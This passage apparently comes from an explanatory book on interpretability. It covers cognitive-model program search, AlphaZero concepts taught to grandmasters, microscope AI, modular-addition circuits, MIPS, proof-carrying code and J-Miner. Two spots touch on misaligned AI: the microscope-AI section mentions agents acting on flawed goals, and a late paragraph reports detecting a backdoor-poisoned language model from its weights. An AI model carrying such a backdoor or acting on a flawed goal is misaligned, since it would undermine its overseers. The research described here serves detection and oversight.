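Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, search directly for readable programs. The data come from humans, rats and fruit flies that chose repeatedly between options and learned from the rewards. A language model receives some of the best-scoring programs so far and writes a new one. The computer then fits the new program's adjustable numbers to the recorded choices and scores how well it predicts other choices. For all three species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models written by researchers. *Discovering Structurally Plausible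 and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) continue this line of work.

Unlike Centaur, such a program shows exactly how each reward changes the next choice. But two programs can have different rules and make identical predictions. Suppose an animal chooses between left and right, and a reward counts as 1. One program stores a value for each side. After every choice, it reduces both values by 20 percent, then adds 0.2 to the chosen side's value if there was a reward. The larger the left value is relative to the right, the more likely the program is to choose left.

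A second program stores only one number, the difference between left and right. It reduces this number by 20 percent after every choice, then adds 0.2 for a reward on the left or subtracts 0.2 for a reward on the right. Start both programs at zero and reward one choice on each side, left first:

| | First program: left value, right value | Left minus right | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a reward on the left | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
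| After a reward on the right | 0.16, 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The last two columns will always match, so no number of choices between left and right can show whether the animal remembers two values or one. An experimenter could instead let it choose between the left side and a new option with a known reward. Only the first program has a value for the left side to compare with that reward.

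## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

The models of judges and gamblers imitated people, but AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess without seeing any human games and plays better than any person. It may therefore rely on regularities that no player has described. Researchers have tried to find some of them and teach them to world chess champions.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

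AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe both parts. The network takes a chess position *z*₀, along with the positions that led to it, and returns two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*z*₀)

Here **p** gives a probability for each possible next move, and *v* is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

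The search repeatedly follows moves that look promising from the current position. Each time, it uses the network to rate the position it reaches and updates its estimate for every move along the way. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, evaluated 70 million. AlphaZero's strength therefore depends heavily on how well the network rates positions.

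Training starts with random weights. AlphaZero plays against itself, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring **p** closer to the probabilities produced by the search and *v* closer to the actual game results. Suppose the network gives a quiet bishop move a probability of 5 percent, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and raises this to 60 percent. Training moves the network's probability towards 60 percent, so the next search starts with a better estimate. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design also mastered shogi and Go, whereas earlier chess and shogi programs were specific to one game.

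A player can query AlphaZero about any position and get the best move and the line of play it predicts will follow. The answer does not show which features of the position mattered or where else the same plan would work.

### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already use. They defined each concept as a number that a program can compute from a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They fitted a linear probe, which predicts that number from a weighted sum of the activations (the outputs of the units) in one layer. If the probe predicts accurately on new positions, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

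Many human concepts became readable in this way, often after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also predicted *v* from piece counts alone, and the weights settled close to the piece values beginners learn. However, a probe shows only a correlation, and a network can contain information it does not use.

The probes were less informative about the later layers. Most of the patterns the researchers found there remained unexplained, and Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) similarly found that human concepts could be read from another strong chess network with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. The later layers might contain ideas that people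 lack, or they might just turn earlier results into a choice of move.

### A concept as a direction

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that people lack. A later version, published in *PNAS* in 2025, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be taught to another player or program to help it solve a task.

They represent a concept as a vector **v**, with one weight for each unit in a layer. This resembles a linear probe, but nobody has to say in advance what the concept is. Instead, the researchers use AlphaZero's search to compare the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected. They look for the vector that solves this problem:

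minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every step *t* and branching point *j*

The vector **z**⁺ₜ contains the layer's activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and **z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ contains those at the same step of a rejected line that branched off at step *j*. The constraint requires the chosen line to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected one at every step. If the plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The norm ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimising it sets most weights to zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraint as written, so a working program needs a positive margin or some other way to exclude it.

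Suppose a layer has only three units, with these activations:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| After two moves | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, −1, 1 |

If the chosen line must score at least 1 point higher each time, the smallest solution is **v** = (0.5, 0, 0), because 0.5 × 2 = 1 in both rows. The second unit does not help, because it is higher in the chosen line after one move and lower after two.

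The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 units each, and one position supplies far fewer comparisons than that. Some vector will therefore almost always separate the chosen line from the rejected ones, even if no single idea lies behind the plan. To improve the odds of finding something advanced, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move. That gap gives the stronger version an expected score of about 61 percent against the weaker. Most of the vectors were still useless.

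### Whether a concept is teachable and new

For each vector, the researchers collected *prototypes*, other positions where the chosen line also scored higher than a rejected one at every step. They then tested whether a weaker network could learn from these positions.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often it chose the same best move as the final version on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

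The student trained on the prototypes improved much more than the one trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further steps of self-play. It also improved more than the other student when tested on random positions. The prototypes were clearly good training material, but part of what the student learned from them was probably better chess in general rather than one particular concept. This stage of selection removed 97.6 percent of the candidate vectors.

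To test whether a concept was new, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. From each set of activations they derived basis vectors, a small set of directions that can be combined to approximate others, and measured how well each basis could reconstruct **v**:

novelty = error with the human basis − error with AlphaZero's basis

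They kept a concept only if this number was positive no matter how many basis vectors they used. This test removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 1.7 percent of the original candidates (0.024 × 0.729).

A grandmaster might still understand a pattern that the test counts as "new", because the test can show only that the pattern is less typical of recorded human games. The test may also be biased, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games.

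### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved positions from three or four concepts, usually four positions per concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's solutions. Finally, they solved new positions from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first or last stage and never told the players which concept a position belonged to.

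| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

"Solved" means the player chose AlphaZero's move. All four players improved, although the fourth solved only one more position than before. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

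The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but its other figures imply at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would suggest. If scores on the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5 percent of the time.

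A larger problem is the lack of a control group. The players may have improved because they had practised this kind of puzzle, or because the solutions taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think such experienced players already look for unobvious ideas. A control group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the second student network did. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the selected concepts. The researchers reasonably call the study a proof of concept.

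### Examples instead of a written rule

In one of the positions, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but is losing if the pawn hasn't moved.

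In another position from the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four positions before the lesson and two of four afterwards. He called the queen move "useful" but the later pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues suggest that in both positions the concept uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That could describe a lot of good chess, and they acknowledge that the common element is not immediately clear. Their method doesn't produce a written description of the concept. They also drew a graph relating the concept to familiar ones, which linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but this doesn't tell a player when to move the bishop to g5.

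The players received solved examples, not an explicit rule. The vector is exact, but a computer can apply it only by running AlphaZero's network to get the activations, and DeepMind has not released the program. Whatever the grandmasters learned may be as hard to put into words as the plant pathologists' skill at diagnosis. Teaching someone what a model has learned therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can write it down.

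Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants described in words what they had learned from the artificial faces, and the researchers could test those descriptions. Similarly, a chess player who had improved could write down when the plan applies, and other players could use the description on new positions. If they chose AlphaZero's move more often than players without the description, it would be at least a rough rule.

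Schut and colleagues doubt that words can capture these concepts without oversimplifying them. They argue that a new concept may need a new term, because any description will resemble ideas people already have. They may be right, but a new term would still need conditions for when to use it. If no short set of conditions works, people may be able to learn the concept from examples but not state it as a readable rule.

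### Microscope AI

The grandmaster study is a small version of a proposal called microscope AI. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) attributes it to Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. People would train a model to predict data, inspect what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions, instead of building an AI system that acts in the world. Hubinger contrasts Google Translate, which is useful for its output, with an interface that would let people read all the knowledge of languages inside it and would be useful even if nobody asked for a translation.

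The case for safety is that a powerful system can do less damage if it takes no actions. An AI agent might act on a flawed goal before anyone noticed the flaw. When the model is used as a microscope, a person decides whether to act on what it has learned, and can reject a plan that makes no sense.

This protection depends on the person understanding the knowledge. Suppose a doctor learned from examples to choose the same treatments as a model, as the grandmasters learned to choose AlphaZero's moves. If the examples contained something like the asthma pattern, the doctor could learn it without seeing a rule to object to, and then repeat the model's mistake even when deciding without the model. Explicit rules are much safer than examples for this use.

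Another objection is that agents can act faster than people who have to study a model first, so companies and countries would be under pressure to use agents. According to Hubinger, Olah himself thought that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. He had not given up on them, partly because the field might change direction. Hubinger adds that a group with a large lead over its rivals might still be able to use them for a while.

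The most capable models may also be impossible to understand. Olah hoped that researchers could eventually turn a network into code that people understand, even if it were as long as the Linux kernel. Researchers have recovered complete algorithms from some very small networks, but AlphaZero is far larger. Olah also expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models approached human ability, then increasingly alien as they surpassed it. The later layers of the chess networks are consistent with this, although the grandmasters' results give some hope that people can learn a few of the alien concepts.

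People still disagree about how well interpretability research is going. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of studying networks' internal mechanisms have failed to give insight into AI behaviour. It notes that Google DeepMind researchers had deprioritised sparse autoencoders, a leading tool that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that the number of successes is rising fast. Microscope AI remains on the research agenda in *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) uses the grandmaster study as its example of learning from a superhuman model.

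*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models should teach people their concepts in conversation. This could supply the missing descriptions, since a student could ask when a plan applies and try out the answer. But it gives up some of the protection that a microscope offers, because the student would again be relying on the model's output, and a fluent explanation might not match what the model does.

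Researchers have also started to look for new knowledge in models trained on scientific data. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that methods for doing this have shown potential for discovering biological concepts in protein models, but calls the overall record mixed. Its main objection is that these methods interpret the model rather than the world.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies in a common chess opening. Two networks gave a knight move a probability of about 90 percent, while the other two gave a pawn move nearly as high a probability. Many experts consider the moves equally good. Someone who studied only one network might conclude that the move it rated highest was clearly better, when the preference came from chance differences in training. In chess, researchers can check such a conclusion by training the network again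 or playing out the games. Researchers who find a pattern in a protein model need a laboratory experiment before they can treat it as a fact about proteins.

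## Programs read out of a network's weights: modular addition and MIPS

Researchers taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts but could not write those concepts down as rules. From much smaller networks, researchers have recovered the whole algorithm and sometimes turned it into a working program.

They did this through mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers look for the steps of a computation in the weights and activations, then alter parts of the network to check whether those steps produce the output.

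### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. A transformer is the kind of network behind language models, and it combines information from different parts of its input through a mechanism called attention.

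The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. By then it had to be using some general rule, and Nanda and colleagues set out to find it.

They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much as the hour hand of a clock adds hours by turning. A number *n* gets the angle 2π*kn*/113, where the whole number *k* sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the number's coordinates on the circle.

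It then needs the coordinates for angle A + B, given those for A and B. The formula comes from rotating a point. The point at angle A is

cos A × (1, 0) + sin A × (0, 1)

Rotating everything by B moves (1, 0) to (cos B, sin B) and (0, 1) to (−sin B, cos B). The point therefore moves to

cos A × (cos B, sin B) + sin A × (−sin B, cos B)

But the rotated point is simply the point at angle A + B, so its coordinates must be

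cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c*, whose angle is C, using the same identity:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when C points in the same direction as A + B, which happens when *c* is the correct remainder.

For example, 9 + 5 can be computed on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and the 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. Those are the coordinates of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, the answer 3 scores 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

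With 113 numbers on one circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network separates them from the right answer by adding the scores from five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score only 1.4, because it is far from the right place on some of the other circles.

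### Testing the account by removing parts

Several patterns fit this account. Activations throughout the network rise and fall at regular intervals as the input numbers change. The weights from the inner units to the output scores consist almost entirely of ten components, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. A sum of five cosines, one per circle, explains 95 percent of the variation in the output scores.

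These patterns could still be by-products that the network does not use, a doubt that also applies to the probes of AlphaZero. To test this, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. The table shows the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

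| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 inner units with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten components between the inner units and the output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten components and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |

Removing what should be essential under this account made the network perform worse than guessing, and removing what should be irrelevant slightly improved its performance. These results are much stronger evidence for the account than a high fidelity score would be.

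The account also helped explain why accuracy on new pairs improved so late. The researchers measured how much of the network's performance depended on the five frequencies and found that the circular method had formed gradually, well before that accuracy jumped. The jump came when training removed what the network had memorised.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that neural networks can do modular addition in more than one way. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda's group had found, and trained networks to add modulo 59. When they fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input, the network still reached perfect accuracy but used a different method, which they called the "Pizza".

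The Clock has to multiply coordinates together. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle:

cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. In the clock example, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies at 210°, halfway out from the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30°, which is on the same line, and both sums equal 2. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying the midpoint's line, with the lines arranged like cuts through a pizza. This requires absolute values, which a network's ordinary layers can compute more easily than multiplication.

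The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 3 and 9 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the clock, although the sums are 0 and 10. The network compensates by combining several circles. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent when it had three.

Since both methods can be perfectly accurate, the final answers cannot distinguish them, like the two programs for an animal's choices. The scores behind the answers can:

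- **Clock:** cos(A + B − C)
- **Pizza:** |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

After the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

Gradually restoring attention produced a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, and some networks may use a mixture of both. Most networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only about 34 percent of one-layer transformers that added perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods for future work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract algorithm behind the known variants.

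Some networks may look harder to read than they are. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks multiply by a less interpretable method than they add, because the multiplication networks seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how those researchers described the numbers mathematically. Multiplication turns into addition if each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, the first five powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. This matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers are described by their exponents, the multiplication network, too, uses only a few frequencies.

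### How MIPS prints a program

Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for simpler networks. Their system, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), turns examples of inputs and outputs into a Python program.

1. **Train a small network.** MIPS uses a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time. At each step it updates its hidden state, a few numbers that serve as its memory, and produces an output from them. MIPS searches for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on a test.
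2. **Simplify it.** Many different sets of weights produce identical outputs. MIPS rewrites the hidden state in a tidier form, adjusts the other weights to compensate, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Convert the hidden state into integers or bits.** If a memory value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5. The values are then 1.5 × *n* + 0.2, where *n* is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and MIPS can replace them with those integers.
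4. **Find formulas.** MIPS can now list how each combination of memory and input leads to the next memory and output. It searches for short formulas that reproduce these tables exactly.
5. **Print the code.** MIPS inserts the formulas into a Python loop that reads the list.

The third step has a long history. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were already extracting simple state-by-state machines from recurrent networks in 1992.

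One of the networks learned to add binary numbers, reading a digit from each number at every step and starting with the ones. Its hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. One bit holds the output digit and the other holds the carry. The printed rules are:

- The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1.

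Here they add 3 (011 in binary) and 1 (001):

| Column | Input digits | Carry in | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is binary 100, or 4. This is the carrying method taught in school, which the network learned from examples alone.

Some printed programs are harder to follow. MIPS's program for outputting 1 when two bits are both 1 is correct, but it uses two memory bits and a six-clause formula. One program for summing the last five numbers in a list updates a variable with the formula −*b* + *c* + 190, whereas a tidier version stores the recent numbers and adds them up. Both summing programs are explicit rules in the sense that a person can execute them, but it is hard to tell from the first what it is for.

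### What MIPS could and could not solve

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small tasks, such as adding recent numbers or finding the largest number so far. They compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest language model at the time. A program counted as a solution only if it was right every time.

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo did not |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved it | 19 | 13 |
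| MIPS did not | 11 | 19 |

MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, but each side had advantages. GPT-4 Turbo saw only a short example of each task and had three attempts, while the networks trained on far more data, and the researchers had dropped any task that the networks could not learn. GPT-4 Turbo, however, had learned from a vast amount of human code. It is also several generations old, so the score does not indicate how MIPS would compare with a current model. The researchers say the benchmark cannot show that MIPS is better than language models in general.

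MIPS failed in two main ways. Sometimes the hidden states almost formed a grid of integers, but noise put a few in the wrong place. The resulting table then contained a few errors, and no short formula fitted it exactly, though a person could often still see the intended rule in it. In other cases, such as networks that found the most common number in a list, the network stored a continuous quantity, which MIPS cannot turn into integers or bits.

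MIPS also failed to extract addition in bases 3 to 7, although a person who understood the program for binary addition could quickly adapt it to those bases.

### Code that carries a proof

The researchers translated the binary adder into Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the translated program adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers correctly. A computer could have tested all of the roughly one million pairs, but proofs can also cover programs with far too many inputs to test, as they did with the extracted decision trees in simplified Pong.

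Tegmark, who worked on both MIPS and the Pizza paper, had already proposed doing this on a much larger scale in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). He and Omohundro argue that powerful AI systems should generally not run as neural networks. Neural networks are good at learning because training can improve the weights a little at a time, whereas changing one symbol in a program may break it. Once a network has found a good algorithm, though, ordinary code might execute it just as efficiently. They therefore propose using networks to discover algorithms, then converting them into proof-carrying code, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. Hardware would run powerful software only if it came with a valid proof.

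People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is mechanical even when the proof was very hard to find. A complete checker for one major proof system takes about 300 lines of Python.

The specification is a much harder problem, although for the adder it is just "the output equals the sum". The bank from the earlier examples could prove that its loan program never refuses someone because of a higher income, but not that the people it approves will repay, because repayment depends on the borrowers as well as the code. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects more generally that a safety proof depends on a model of the world, so someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues for extreme scepticism about obtaining strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

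Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easier to write down, such as requiring that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also argue that proof is the only reliable protection against a highly capable adversary, because if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to break the system. That reasoning applies only to the mathematical description of the system, and a real machine can fail in ways the description leaves out.

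Even with a good specification, the proposal works only if someone can turn the network's learned abilities into manageable code. Copying a network's arithmetic into Python line by line would be easy, but the result would be as hard to understand as the network. The successes so far come from tasks like addition, for which short programs exist.

### Larger networks

Most of the networks in these studies are tiny. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), as a challenge to the field. The largest one that ARC thought it more or less fully understood, by its strict standard, had 32 parameters. Nanda's network has more than 200,000 weights, but its regular structure made it possible to describe most of them at once. *AlgZoo* mentions the work on modular addition and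 still concludes that the field is not close to fully understanding even these small networks.

Automated extraction has moved from recurrent networks to transformers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that is easier to convert into a program. It performed about as well as MIPS on the tasks they shared, and could also handle continuous values. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small transformers of an ordinary design as equivalent programs, then removed every part that made little difference to the output. For one network that found the most frequent character in a string, this shrank the program from about 16 million lines to three, which count the characters and output the most common one.

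Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90 percent of inputs, a lower standard than for MIPS. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 artificial languages where the network still worked on longer inputs than it had trained on. They failed whenever the network could not handle longer inputs. Those networks probably relied on a patchwork of shortcuts, so there may have been no short program to find. The researchers think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but it might contain short programs for particular tasks. For a single narrow decision, researchers can look for rules over a language model's internal readings, as the next section describes.

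By late 2026, language models could do some of this work themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Within about six minutes, each produced a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

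This network was unusually easy to read because GPT-6 Astra had written its weights directly, without any training. Astra had in effect converted a program into a network with only 815 nonzero weights. On three new games with normally trained networks, Astra could work out where objects appear on the board but mostly missed how the game works, such as which action does what. When Astra tried to write a network to recognise handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50 percent accuracy, compared with 97 percent for a trained network of the same size. Nobody has a short list of rules for recognising a handwritten 9, and a trained network may not contain one either.

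The researchers also tested whether Astra could find planted faults. In all ten attempts, it picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, using only the weights. It never identified the input that triggered the bad behaviour or what the behaviour was.

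## Short rules for a fine-tuned language model's verdicts: J-Miner

Developers often fine-tune a language model, training it further on labelled examples, to make one narrow decision, such as whether a text message is spam. The model then outputs only a label. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to express the logic of such classifiers as short rules over words. The method reads intermediate results out of the network and fits a rule to them, whereas the mechanistic interpretability work on addition reconstructs the network's computation.

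### From activations to words

A language model processes a message in layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every word. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the activations into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's next word. The middle layers store information in a different form, so applying the same matrix to their activations often gives gibberish.

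J-Miner solves this with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would change the last layer, averaged over many texts, and stores these average effects in a matrix J. For a list of activations **h**,

word scores = U · norm(J**h**)

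where norm rescales the result and U is the model's own final matrix. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model likely to say, now or later in the text.

J-Miner builds a rule from these words in four steps:

1. **Read the messages.** At every position in a message, and in each layer from a little past the middle of the network, it keeps the three highest-scoring words.
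2. **Turn the words into variables.** The variable "worse" is 1 if that word appears anywhere in the readings for a message and 0 if it does not. J-Miner drops words that would give away the label, such as "spam", and words that turn up in fewer than 3 percent of messages.
3. **Rank the variables.** Suppose "click" appears for 80 percent of the messages that the classifier calls spam and for 10 percent of the rest. The gap is 70 points. J-Miner keeps the variables with the largest gaps, usually 16 of them.
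4. **Fit a rule to the classifier's verdicts.** The rule is either a Boolean formula, which joins at most five conditions with "and" and "or", or a scorecard.

### One verdict by hand

The scorecard gives each variable *c* a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ

The verdict is positive if *z* is above zero and negative otherwise. One of the test messages, for a classifier that judges sentiment, reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The readings for it include "amazing", "bad" and "worse". Here is the calculation with five variables, invented weights and a constant of 0.3:

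| Variable | Weight | Present? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | +1.2 | yes | +1.2 |
| happy | +1.4 | no | 0 |
| bad | −1.8 | yes | −1.8 |
| worse | −1.5 | yes | −1.5 |
| dead | −0.9 | no | 0 |

The total is 0.3 + 1.2 − 1.8 − 1.5 = −1.8, so the verdict is negative, which matches the classifier. The Boolean formula for this task gives the same verdict using a cruder rule, under which a message can be positive only if "bad" and "worse" are both absent.

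### How closely the rules follow the classifiers

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with 0.8 billion weights, for each of nine tasks. For the six tasks with two possible answers, they built the rules from about 1,200 to 2,400 messages per task and tested them on 300 to 600 others. For comparison, they fitted scorecards of the same size that use literal words, so "worse" counts as present only if the message contains it. All figures are percentages.

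| Task | Classifier accuracy | Fidelity, 1 variable | Fidelity, 16 variables | Fidelity, 16 literal words | Accuracy, 16 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam texts | 98.0 | 95.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment | 90.5 | 69.8 | 84.3 | 62.3 | 80.8 |
| Formality | 94.8 | 83.3 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 92.5 |
| Film reviews | 94.5 | 76.0 | 89.5 | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| Toxic comments | 85.5 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 61.0 | 84.3 |
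| Sarcastic headlines | 88.8 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 73.8 |
| Average | 92.0 | 76.7 | 88.8 | 71.7 | 86.3 |

A single variable matched the classifiers' verdicts an average of 76.7 percent of the time, which is impressive given that always giving the more common verdict would match them between 50 and 57 percent of the time. Results varied widely by task, and one variable was nearly enough for spam but nearly useless for sarcasm. The Boolean formulas averaged 86.0 percent.

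The results also held for larger Qwen models and for small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Across 24 combinations of task and model, the 16-variable scorecards had a fidelity of 77 to 95 percent and always beat the literal words. The advantage was smaller on the three tasks with more than two answers. For sorting posts by how hateful they are, the scorecard matched the classifier 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for literal words.

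The comparison with literal words is fair in that both rules are equally short on the page. But anyone can check a message for the word "worse", while computing the variable "worse" takes most of a neural network. Much of what makes a 16-variable rule so effective is the computation the network does to produce those variables before the rule is applied.

### Where the classifiers were wrong

The classifiers gave the wrong answer on 281 of the 3,300 test messages. J-Miner's scorecards reproduced 66.2 percent of these errors, while the literal-word rules reproduced 50.9 percent, about what a coin toss would give. This is evidence that the scorecards follow the classifiers and not just the obvious content of the messages.

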